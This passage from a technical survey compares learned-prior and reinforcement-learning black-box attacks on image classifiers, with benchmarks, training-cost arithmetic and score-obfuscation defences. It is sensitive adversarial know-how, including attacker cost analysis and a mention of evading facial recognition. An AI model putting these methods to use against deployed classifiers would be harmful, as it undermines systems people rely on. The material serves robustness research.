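| ResNet-50, untargeted | 8.8 / 2.9 | 5.1 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 2.8 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 16.6 / 10.2 | 6.1 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 76.9 / 67.1 | 75.1 / 52.0 | 62.5 / 27.8 | 34.4 / 12.1 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 74.5 / 62.5 | 72.2 / 45.2 | 51.5 / 16.5 | 17.4 / 3.5 |
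| Inception v3, targeted | 77.5 / 74.4 | 76.4 / 70.6 | 70.9 / 60.1 | 59.8 / 49.5 |

Meta Square Attack did slightly worse in two cases, the untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with 2,500 and 5,000 queries. The difference was three images out of 1,000 each time, which could easily be chance. In the other untargeted attacks, little room for improvement remained after the first thousand queries.

The largest gains in the paper were on targeted attacks, at about 35 points on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with 2,500 queries. On all three victim models, Meta Square Attack with 2,500 queries roughly matched or beat the original schedule with 5,000. The gains were smallest on Inception v3, where they never exceeded 11 points.

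But these experiments don't include AutoAttack's schedule, and the original schedule was again a poor fit. For targeted attacks, it starts with squares covering 1% of the image and shrinks them to about three pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image after 40% of the budget. With a budget of 500, the attack therefore makes its last 300 proposals with tiny squares, and on ResNet-50 it succeeded on fewer than 1% of the images. A slower hand-made schedule might have achieved much of the improvement, as AutoAttack's did on the defended ImageNet models.

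### A different rule for the $\ell_2$ norm

Square Attack builds its perturbations differently under an $\ell_2$ bound, where enlarging the change in one place means reducing it elsewhere. Yatsura and colleagues trained a new size controller for this case and kept the colour controller from the $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They tested the combination on five robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with a bound of 0.5.

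They describe the improvement as about three points at every budget, which is correct for the comparison with the original schedule. AutoAttack's schedule was better than the original on all five victims, and the gain over it was smaller:

| Queries | Gain over AutoAttack's schedule, five victims |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3 to 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| 2,500 | 1.2 to 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 to 2.1 points |

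Here the controllers help more in long attacks than in short ones, the reverse of the $\ell_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10. Roughly half of the gain at 5,000 queries comes from the colour controller, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points when added to AutoAttack's schedule.

The $\ell_\infty$ size controller didn't carry over as well to the $\ell_2$ attack. With uniform colours, it gave slightly worse results than AutoAttack's schedule on all five victim models at every budget of 1,000 queries or more. The controller transferred from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet without retraining, but an attacker who changes the norm has to train a new one.

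## 2023 to 2026: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Yatsura and colleagues trained their controllers to do as well as possible with the next square, ignoring its effect on later ones. Reinforcement learning, the method behind ZO-RL, instead rewards an attacker for its progress over the whole attack. It needs no derivative of the search, so it works even though the search accepts or rejects each change.

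### An attack as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the attack to be a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, give a simple version. The state is the current image, its true class and the victim's probabilities:

$$s_t=\big(x_t,\;y,\;f(x_t)\big).$$

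The agent, which is the network that chooses the actions, picks five of the image's values and changes each by up to 0.05. The attack keeps the change if it lowers the victim's probability for the true class, $f_y$, and otherwise leaves the image as it was. The reward is the drop in log-probability,

$$r_t=\log f_y(x_t)-\log f_y(x_{t+1}).$$

For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is 0.29. If a change is rejected, the reward is zero. Each episode is an attack on one image, and each step takes one query. The episode ends when the victim misclassifies the image or the agent runs out of steps.

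Domico and colleagues give later rewards less weight, as in ZO-RL, where the action is a search direction. They set the discount factor to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent that trains on some images and then attacks others has a learned prior, because its weights store what worked in earlier attacks. The same training algorithm gives the agent no learned prior if it starts from random weights on every image.

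### RLAB: how many patches to change

RLAB dates from a 2022 workshop paper, *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023) described it more fully in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*. The attack divides an image into 2 × 2 pixel patches and adds faint Gaussian noise to some of them.

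At every step, RLAB measures how much adding noise to each patch, or removing noise already there, would change the victim's probability for the true class. It then sorts the patches by this effect into two lists, one for adding noise and one for removing it. The agent receives these lists, the class probabilities and the recent $\ell_2$ sizes of the perturbation, and chooses a number $N$, up to 8 on ImageNet. The attack adds noise to the top $N+1$ patches on the first list and removes it from the top $N$ on the second. Removing noise lets the attack undo earlier changes that no longer help.

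The reward is the shift in probability from the true class to other classes, divided by the change in the perturbation's $\ell_2$ size. The agent is a dueling DQN, a network that estimates the total future reward of each possible $N$ by adding the reward expected from the current state to an estimate of how much better or worse that $N$ is than the average choice.

RLAB therefore learns very little about where images are vulnerable, because the locations come from the sorted lists, which are based on new measurements on the victim. The main experiments in the 2023 paper and its successor, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), don't compare the agent with an attack that always uses the same $N$, so the benefit of the training is unknown.

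Sarkar and colleagues report a 100% success rate for RLAB on three ImageNet victims, with means of 169 queries on ResNet-50, 132 on Inception v3 and 98 on VGG-16. They quote 401, 352 and 142 for Square Attack. But the RLAB means almost certainly exclude the queries used to test noise on each patch. A 224 × 224 image has 112 × 112 = 12,544 patches, so testing each one separately takes 12,544 evaluations of the victim, about 74 times the reported mean for a whole attack on ResNet-50. Their pseudocode also limits an attack to 3,500 iterations, which equals their query budget and suggests that they counted each step as one query. If every step tests all the patches, 169 steps take more than two million evaluations.

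Sarkar and colleagues describe the measurement as a "one-shot filter operation" that takes a few cycles on a GPU. But a remote service would still count each altered image as a query, so the comparison with Square Attack is not valid for an attacker who pays per query.

They trained on 80% of the validation images and tested on the other 20%, but don't report the number of training queries. For ImageNet, 80% is 40,000 images, and measuring every patch of each image once would take about 500 million evaluations. They also don't report testing an agent trained on one victim against another.

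### QTRL: moving through an autoencoder's code

Zerou Ma and Tao Feng introduced QTRL in *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They are not the Ma and Feng who led the work on the Simulator Attack and CG-Attack. In QTRL, an autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, with 20 numbers for MNIST and 384 for CIFAR-10, and the agent changes this code instead of changing pixels directly. The code is the agent's state. Each action raises or lowers one entry by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, which gives 1,152 actions on CIFAR-10. The decoder turns the new code back into an image, which the attacker sends to the victim.

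Training has two phases. In the first, the agent earns a reward when the highest probability of any wrong class exceeds its previous maximum, and a bonus when the agent fools the victim. The second phase adds a reward for staying close to the original image, measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The agent also retries images on which it has failed. Ma and Feng trained a separate network for each class.

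On CIFAR-10, QTRL succeeded on 99.5% of images with a mean of 4.65 queries against ResNet-32, and on 99.7% with a mean of 4.25 against VGG-19. Most attacks in the literature need far more queries, but QTRL changed the images much more freely. The paper reports no norm bound for the experiments, and the mean SSIM was only 0.765 for ResNet-32 and 0.738 for VGG-19.

The autoencoder may account for part of the attack's success. The victim always receives the decoder's output, which has lost some detail before the agent changes anything. Ma and Feng don't report how often the victims misclassify images that have only been through the autoencoder. Because the attack uses a mean of only four or five queries, even a modest number of such errors would matter.

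Their comparison table also takes its other results from earlier papers. For ResNet-32, it lists CG-Attack at 81.6 queries and RLAB at 60, but Sarkar and colleagues list the same two figures for ResNet-50. Feng and colleagues had measured the CG-Attack figure on a ResNet-110.

The two-phase design seems to improve query efficiency only slightly. Against ResNet-32, agents trained with a single reward throughout needed 5.06 and 5.28 queries on average, compared with 4.65 for the full method. They succeeded on 99.0% and 98.4% of images.

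QTRL's agent trains by querying the classifier it will later attack. Ma and Feng give a formula for how many attacks would offset the resources used in training, but they don't give a value for those resources or report the number of training queries. They also don't say clearly whether the agent had seen the test images during training.

QTRL's transfer experiment, as described, tests finished images rather than the agent. Images made against VGG-19 fooled ResNet-32 99.3% of the time, and images made against ResNet-32 fooled VGG-19 98.4% of the time. These rates are unusually high. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, perturbations that PGD made on a ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-18 on only 35.5% of images. One explanation is that QTRL's images are degraded enough to confuse almost any classifier. The reported mean query counts, 6.35 and 8.01, are higher than on the original victims, which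 is hard to explain if the experiment only resubmitted finished images.

### A cleaner test of reuse

Domico and colleagues provide better evidence about reusing an agent, because they limited the perturbation and attacked images that the agent had not trained on. They trained on half of the CIFAR-10 test images and attacked the other half, and did the same with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their main agent was limited to perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.3. The table shows success rates and mean queries per success on the new images.

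| Dataset and victim | Trained agent | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 |

The agent had a higher success rate than Square Attack in four of the six tests, though its advantage was mostly small. Its results on new images were close to those on its training images, so what it had learned carried over. In the abstract, Domico and colleagues claim 17% more success than existing attacks. That figure comes from another version of the agent, which has no fixed bound on the perturbation but is rewarded for keeping it small. On the SVHN VGG-16, this version succeeded on 65% of images, 17 points more than Square Attack, but its perturbations averaged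 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. When both attacks had the same bound, the difference was 12 points.

They also tracked the agent's success rate during training, which helps separate the effect of learning from that of the search itself. For the bounded agent, the rate rose by an average of 8.7% on ViT-B/16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on VGG-16. These figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the untrained agent already fooled VGG-16 on about half the images. An untrained agent makes more or less random changes and keeps those that help, so it is a form of random search.

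Training took 1,200 policy updates. Domico and colleagues don't give the number of steps per update, but at the common settings of 1,000 to 2,000, training would take 1.2 to 2.4 million queries. They tested the agent only on the victim it had trained on. They suggest that a trained agent could adapt to a new victim faster than one starting from scratch, but leave testing this to future work.

### RIBA: a new agent for every image

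By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that trains a new agent on each image and stops as soon as the victim misclassifies it.

An action in RIBA is a complete perturbation, and every episode lasts one step. The state is the original image, which never changes, so neither of RIBA's two components needs it as an input. The reward is the margin, computed from log-probabilities.

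The actor is a Gaussian distribution over perturbations, with one mean and one spread for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker draws a vector $\delta$ from it and submits

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(x+\varepsilon\tanh\delta,\;0,\;1\big),$$

which always respects the $\ell_\infty$ bound because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1. The critic $Q$ is a small network with six hidden units that predicts the reward of any $\delta$. It trains on the stored pairs of perturbations and rewards from all queries so far, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. The actor then changes its means and spreads to lower

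$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(\delta)-Q(\delta)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the actor's distribution. The $Q$ term moves the distribution towards perturbations that the critic rates highly, and the $\alpha$ term keeps it from becoming too narrow. This is a simplified form of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The actor can use the critic's gradient to improve without querying the victim, whose weights are hidden. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. It uses each stored result in many updates, whereas NES discards each result after one gradient estimate. The critic plays the same role as the Simulator in Ma and colleagues' attack, but it learns only from perturbations of the current image.

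More actor updates help only up to a point, because the actor can exploit errors in a critic trained on few results. Raising the number of updates from 20 to 120 reduced the mean number of queries from 120 to 107, and 160 updates gave 108. Other choices mattered much more. For example, using plain probabilities instead of logarithms in the reward raised the mean to 579. While the victim is still confident, the probability of a wrong class might rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, which barely changes the plain reward but adds 2.3 to the logarithm of the probability.

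The target for the actor's entropy, a measure of how widely the actor spreads its samples, also had a large effect. RIBA averaged 306 queries with the usual target of −3,072 and 107 with a target of −3, so it does better with more exploration than soft actor-critic normally uses. If the spread is equal across all the values, these targets correspond to standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.24.

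### RIBA against Square Attack

Krone and colleagues attacked 9,498 CIFAR-10 images with a bound of 8/255 and 1,000 ImageNet images with a bound of 0.05. The budget was 10,000 queries. The means and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Victim | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
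| ImageNet, Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

RIBA's mean query count was 27% lower than Square Attack's on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was 8% higher against Inception v3 and 52% higher against ViT-B/16. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries widens the gap on Inception v3 to about 22%.

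Krone and colleagues emphasise that RIBA does better than Square Attack on difficult images. On the hardest 5% for Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. On ViT-B/16, however, RIBA had a lower median but a much higher mean, which implies that its slowest attacks took longer than Square Attack's. The lower median does fit Krone and colleagues' explanation that Square Attack's initial stripes suit convolutional networks better than transformers.

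RIBA's main settings were all tuned on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the architecture on which it then had its clearest advantage, while Square Attack ran with its recommended settings. On ImageNet, RIBA used the same settings but searched for a 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarged it, with an additional step for Inception v3's larger input. Some of the difference in results between the datasets may therefore come from tuning.

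RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once. With batches of eight, it needed 24 calls to the victim instead of 107, but those calls contained about 190 images, so it used more queries in total. Krone and colleagues call this ability unique to RIBA, although NES and CG-Attack also draw groups of candidates that an attacker could submit together.

### Is training beforehand fair?

Krone and colleagues object that RLAB and QTRL depart from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to perturb each image independently with as few queries as possible. The objection is strong when the agent trains on the victim classifier. Domico and colleagues' agent may have used more than a million queries before its first test attack, and the mean query counts in their table exclude these. An attacker with only one image to alter would do better to attack it without first training an agent.

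Domico and colleagues consider a different attacker, who returns to the same victim many times, for example to evade a facial recognition system. For this attacker, discarding the results of every attack is wasteful, and the training queries only have to be made once. Someone testing their own classifier on thousands of images is in the same position, and may not pay for queries at all. Requiring attacks on different images to be independent therefore suits only some uses of black-box attacks.

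The objection is also much weaker when the prior comes from models the attacker owns, as in Meta Square Attack, because training the prior then requires no queries to the victim. Domico and colleagues mention training on a surrogate as a way to avoid detection. But this would work only if the agent stayed effective on a victim it had never queried, and none of the experiments with RLAB, QTRL or their own agent tested that.

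Krone and colleagues compared RIBA only with attacks that use neither surrogates nor pretraining, so its results can't show that prior training is unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, RIBA's mean query count was about a quarter lower than Square Attack's. MCG's pretrained generator had reduced Square Attack's mean by about four-fifths, though on different CIFAR-10 victim models.

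## 2021 to 2026: independent comparisons, training costs and defended victims

Attack designers measured most of the savings reported so far themselves, and they also chose the victims, query budgets and rival attacks. Three later studies compare attacks from many papers, but only one reran a large number of attacks under common conditions. Rerunning matters because copied figures are easily misplaced, as one was in QTRL's comparison table.

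The 2021 survey *Back in Black* covers 20 attacks. Seven are score-based, including Meta Attack, P-RGF, TREMBA and Square Attack. The survey collects results reported in the original papers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and explains when they can be compared, which depends on what each paper allowed the attacker to do. Results for learned priors often aren't comparable by this standard. For example, Du and colleagues' query counts aren't comparable with Ma and colleagues' because Du and colleagues used much smaller perturbations.

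The survey groups attacks mainly by what the victim returns, which leaves out a large difference in whether they rely on source models. It says score-based attacks need no knowledge of the victim's dataset because they train no substitute model. That is true of Square Attack, but Meta Attack, P-RGF and TREMBA all rely on source models.

### Attackers with unequal knowledge

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), classified 164 attacks by the attacker's knowledge instead. Their scheme has four dimensions:

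- whether the attacker can query the victim before submitting the final image
- how much each answer contains: the top label, the scores of the top $k$ classes, or the scores of every class
- the quality of the data the attacker has at the start
- the quantity of that data

Attacks with learned priors can be further divided by the attacker's access to pretrained models. Most of them query the victim and read its scores for every class, so they differ mainly in the data and models they start with.

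Suya and colleagues found that some researchers had compared new attacks with older ones that were given less knowledge. In one case, the older attack could query the victim but had no surrogate. When Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to the older attack, the new attack no longer outperformed it.

Several comparisons of learned priors have the same weakness, in that the learned method had access to more source models than the baseline. Du and colleagues gave Meta Attack three source models on CIFAR-10 and Bandits none. Ma and colleagues trained the Simulator on 14 source models for the CIFAR datasets and gave P-RGF one surrogate. Yin and colleagues ran Square Attack with and without MCG, which shows what the generator adds for an attacker who has no surrogate. A fairer baseline would start Square Attack from a perturbation that PGD found on the same surrogate. MCG would probably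 still do better on ResNet-18, where its generator's first perturbation succeeded more often than PGD's, but the gap would be smaller.

The appropriate baseline also depends on the kind of attack. Suya and colleagues report that random search tends to work better under a fixed bound, especially $\ell_\infty$, while gradient estimation works better for minimizing the perturbation. Feng and colleagues tested CG-Attack under an $\ell_\infty$ bound but did not compare it with Square Attack, one of the strongest attacks that need no surrogate.

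Extra information from the victim doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to victims that return only their top $k$ scores. The adapted attacks got the best results so far in that setting but were still weaker than attacks that see only the label. Learned priors that work well when the victim returns every score may therefore do much worse against a service that returns only a few.

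### Sixteen score-based attacks under the same conditions

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented and ran 29 query attacks, 16 of them score-based. They tested the attacks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. On ImageNet, the perturbation bounds were 0.03 under $\ell_\infty$ and 3 under $\ell_2$. The team used the settings recommended in each attack's original paper where there were any, and otherwise searched for reasonable values.

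Four of the 16 attacks have learned priors: AdvFlow, CG-Attack, MCG and NP-Attack. NP-Attack models the structure of images with a kind of autoencoder. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among the score-based attacks, both targeted and untargeted, but describe P-RGF's performance as comparable. The other strong attacks included CG-Attack and BASES, which uses the victim's outputs to adjust the weights of several surrogates. AdvFlow, which learns only from images, reached a high success rate but needed many queries.

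The P-RGF result suggests that much of MCG's advantage comes from having a surrogate, since P-RGF has one but no generator, meta-training or record of earlier attacks. By Suya and colleagues' standard, P-RGF is also a fairer comparison for MCG than Square Attack, which has no surrogate.

BlackboxBench is also not fully independent, because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, co-wrote the papers that introduced CG-Attack and MCG. People who had worked on MCG were probably better at configuring it than at configuring competing methods, though this doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public.

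Zheng and colleagues write that methods before 2022 mostly improved either the success rate or the number of queries, and that attacks using surrogates then improved both. The date is misleading because they cite a 2022 journal article for P-RGF, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2019.

The size of the permitted perturbation also affects how much a prior can add. In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ResNet-50, MCG had the highest success rate at a bound of 1/255, at only 31%, and Zheng and colleagues give the same figure for Square Attack. At 32/255, every attack except NES reached 100%. Success rates can therefore differ only between these extremes, though a prior can still save queries at the upper end. BlackboxBench computes mean queries over successful attacks only, so its means have the usual bias.

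The random choice of test images is less of a concern. Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the averages varied little between sets. But the number of queries per image varied widely, even within one class, and some images were difficult for every attack.

The benchmark doesn't include Meta Attack, ZO-LSTM, TREMBA, the Simulator Attack, LeBA, Meta Square Attack or any of the reinforcement learning agents. Its ranking therefore covers perturbation generators but not learned update rules, imitators or controllers.

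### Quoted figures and matched re-runs

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports both quoted and re-run figures for the same rival attacks, so the two can be compared. STROKE is a score-based attack that paints thin coloured rectangles over small parts of an image. It tries 25 random rectangles at a time and keeps the best one. Once the rectangles cover enough of the image, it replaces them one by one, accepting a replacement only if the victim's confidence falls. It needs no training or surrogate.

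The two main competing methods are IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches, and Patch-RS, a random search with a single patch. For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues took both methods' results from the IMPACT paper. They then reran both on ResNet-50 with the same images, hardware and method of counting queries. The table gives results for untargeted attacks covering nominally 2% of the image and counts each failure as the full 10,000 queries.

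| Attack | Figures | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | own runs | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | quoted | 96.4% | 1,044 | |
| IMPACT | re-run | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | quoted | 93.6% | 1,408 | |
| Patch-RS | re-run | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE needed 24% fewer queries than IMPACT in the quoted figures, but only 5% fewer in the matched test. Re-running Patch-RS instead widened the gap. The change was much larger on ViT-B/16, where Patch-RS's mean rose from a quoted 1,524 queries to 2,915, although its success rate also rose, from 91.8% to 94.3%. Gupta and colleagues call the re-run results broadly consistent with the published ones, which is fair for the success rates but not for this query count.

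The matched test also shows that attacks with similar query counts can differ greatly in running time. STROKE and IMPACT used almost the same number of queries, but IMPACT took about a hundred times as long.

One condition, the area limit, remained unmatched. STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average coverage over the whole batch, including images it has already fooled, reaches the limit. If it fools 90% of the images with 0.5% of their area covered, coverage of the remaining 10% can reach 15.5% before the batch average reaches a 2% limit, unless the attack first hits its limit on the number of rectangles. STROKE may therefore have used more area than its rivals on the hardest images.

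Gupta and colleagues also replaced the rectangles with circles and ellipses of about the same area. On ResNet-50, the success rate dropped from 99.4% to between 95.2% and 96.8%. On ViT-B/16, the two ellipses did slightly better than the rectangles and used about 30% fewer queries. The search procedure therefore seems to matter more than the shape.

Neither IMPACT nor Patch-RS has a learned prior, so the STROKE experiments don't show how a learned prior would compare with such a simple search.

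### When training pays for itself

A query count that starts with the first test image leaves out any queries the attacker spent on training. Let $C$ be the number of training queries to the victim and $s$ the average number that the prior then saves on each image. After $n$ images, the attacker has saved $ns$ queries, so the prior has paid for itself only when

$$n > \frac{C}{s}.$$

With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $s = 1{,}000$, the attacker breaks even after 1,000 images. An attacker with 100 images uses 900,000 more queries than it would without training, while one with 10,000 images uses 9 million fewer. At $2.40 per thousand queries, training costs $2,400 and saves $2.40 per image.

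Training an agent can easily take more queries than the agent later saves. Common settings would imply that Domico and colleagues' agent took between 1.2 and 2.4 million queries to train. If so, its saving of 91 queries per success over Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 would offset them after about 13,000 to 26,000 successes, more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. On the SVHN ResNet-50, the agent's successful attacks used more queries than Square Attack's, so by this measure it would never offset its training queries.

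The number of queries that training saves should be measured against the best attack available without training. Recording the Simulator's training data took 6 million queries, which Ma and colleagues made to their own models. On the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272 under $\ell_2$, the Simulator saved 59 queries per image compared with Bandits, so an attacker who had to buy the training queries would break even after about 102,000 images. Compared with the same attack using an untrained substitute, the Simulator saved only 13 queries per image, which raises the break-even point to about 460,000 images.

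A prior can also offset its training queries by raising the success rate. Suppose that an attack without a prior averages 2,000 queries per image, including failures, and fools 80% of images, and that a prior changes these figures to 1,200 and 90%. The number of queries per fooled image falls from 2,500 to about 1,333. The savings then offset a million training queries after about 950 attacked images, compared with 1,250 if the attacker counts only the 800 queries saved per image. This calculation assumes that the attacker can replace one image with another.

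$C$ is zero when all the training uses the attacker's own models, because those queries never reach the victim. Under the formula, any positive saving then reduces the total number of victim queries from the first image. But the attacker needs data and models for this training, and the requirements vary widely.

| Prior | Victim queries for training | Models | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | none | three source models, with gradients | 10,000 from the same dataset |
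| AdvFlow | none | none | the victim's training images or similar ones |
| CG-Attack | none | three surrogates | images similar to the victim's |
| Meta Square Attack | none | one source model, with gradients | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| Domico and colleagues' agent | perhaps 1.2 to 2.4 million | none | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 |

These requirements are often harder to meet than public benchmarks suggest. Anyone can download ImageNet photographs and classifiers trained on them, but an attacker facing a classifier of medical scans or factory parts may have no comparable images and would have to collect them and train source models first. MCG's savings were smaller when the surrogate and the victim had learned different classes, which shows that a poor match reduces $s$ even when $C$ is zero.

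The attacker's own computation also takes time, and the Simulator's meta-training takes three days. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks by what they achieve in a fixed time, because an attacker cares how long the local work takes. They applied this to attacks that only transfer perturbations from surrogates, and found that some reached higher success rates when every method had the same time instead of the same number of steps.

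They also describe a case where victim queries cost almost nothing. An attacker may have the model on their own hardware, encrypted so that they can run it but not read its weights. Training on the victim is then limited mainly by time.

If the owner replaces the victim with a new version, a prior trained on the old one may be less useful. An attacker who retrains for each version has to recover $C$ before the next version appears.

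### Defences that blur or alter the scores

Some defences store recent queries and look for the groups of nearly identical images that an attack produces. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that this kind of detection limits how many queries an attacker can make. The mean number of queries then matters less than the share of images fooled before the limit. A prior that often succeeds on its first query would be more valuable under such a limit, but training one on the victim would be harder.

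Other defences change the classifier's answers to queries. RND (random noise defence) adds noise to each image before classifying it, boundary defence adds noise to the output, and RLS multiplies the logits by a random factor. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as ways to make an attacker use more queries.

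A small amount of noise in the victim's answers can hide the differences that an attack measures. If a change to the image lowers the true class's lead by 0.001, and the noise on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise on the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The measured difference then has the correct sign only 53% of the time. Learned priors that adapt to the victim depend on the same differences, so Meta Attack would fine-tune its network on inaccurate gradient estimates, P-RGF would wrongly estimate how useful its surrogate is, and the success averages in Meta Square Attack would partly reflect noise.

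A third group of defences alters the scores systematically without changing the predicted class. AAA (adversarial attack on attackers) makes the reported loss move in the wrong direction over parts of its range. Fu and colleagues found that its protection depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The AAA-sine version's accuracy was 61.7% under an ordinary attack and 41.5% under one designed to defeat it.

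They designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to hold up better against attackers who know about it. Let $m$ be the top class's true lead over the runner-up. DLD divides the possible values of $m$ into intervals of length $\tau$. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval containing $m$, and $r=(m-b)/\tau$ is the position within it, the reported lead is

$$\tilde m=\begin{cases} b+\tau\,\big(h+(1-h)\,r\big) & \text{if } r\in S,\\ b+\tau\,h\,(1-r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

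Here $h$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $S$ is a set of narrow bands within the interval. As the true lead falls, the reported lead falls in the first case and rises in the second.

One illustration from Fu and colleagues uses $\tau=8$, $h=0.3$ and bands from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 to 0.4 and so on. As an attack lowers the true lead from 2.8 to 2.0 and then to 1.2, the reported lead falls from 4.36 to 1.80 and then rises to 3.24. A random search would reject the second step because the reported lead rises, even though the true lead falls. Because the bands are narrow, small changes in the true lead keep switching between the two cases.

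The reported lead never differs from the true lead by more than $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ may strengthen the defence, but it makes the scores less useful to ordinary users. DLD needs only the model's scores and almost no computation. Fu and colleagues report that DLD kept accuracy on ImageNet higher than AAA and RND did, even under the worst adaptive attack. DLD has no effect on label-only attacks, because it never changes the label.

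Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) works on the direction of the gradient. It chooses the reported probabilities $\tilde p$ to minimise

$$\nabla m\cdot\nabla\tilde m\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\tilde p-p\|_1\le\xi,$$

while keeping the same top class. In this formula $m$ and $\tilde m$ are the true and reported leads in probability, $p$ is the true probability vector, and $\xi$ limits the distortion. If the product is negative, a small step that lowers the reported lead as fast as possible raises the true one. GCD needs no retraining, but unlike DLD it uses the model's derivatives, so the defender must have access to the weights.

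Javeri and colleagues tested GCD against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They report stronger protection than earlier defences, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. They also claim to have proved that GCD slows gradient estimation, but their theorem only gives an upper limit on the average size of the gradient that remains after a given number of steps. This limit rises when the true and reported gradients point in opposite directions. A higher limit allows a slower attack but doesn't prove that the attack is slower.

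### Learned priors against defended victims

Zheng and colleagues' BlackboxBench tested MCG, which uses a learned prior, against adversarial training, RND and AAA in targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet models. MCG had the highest success rate of the score-based attacks and used the fewest queries, and its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. Across the attacks tested, adversarial training mainly lowered the success rate, RND mainly raised the number of queries, and AAA lowered the success rate markedly.

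MCG's small loss is plausible because most of its improvement comes from training before the attack, and changing the victim's answers can't undo that training.

The evidence for DLD and GCD is less direct. Fu and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues describe only query attacks without learned priors, namely gradient estimators and random searches, and their theoretical analyses cover the same two kinds. GCD could be especially damaging to P-RGF. If the reported slope along a surrogate's direction has the wrong sign, P-RGF reverses the direction, which would move the image the wrong way when the surrogate is good.

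Adversarial training may also leave a model vulnerable to kinds of perturbation it was not trained on. STROKE succeeded on every image against two ResNet-50s trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations, with means of 381 and 243 queries, compared with 796 on the ordinary ResNet-50. Its rectangles change a few pixels by large amounts, a kind of change those models had not trained on. Against PatchGuard, a defence designed for patches, its success rate fell to 55.2% and its mean rose to 4,817 queries.

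## Which priors carry over to new architectures

A defended classifier is only one kind of victim that a prior may not have been prepared for. After training, the attacker may face:

- new images, with the same victim as in training
- a new model from a family seen in training, such as a deeper VGG
- a new family of convolutional network, such as a residual network after training on VGGs
- a transformer, after training on convolutional networks
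- an adversarially trained model, after training on standard ones, or the reverse
- a new dataset, with different classes and perhaps a different image size

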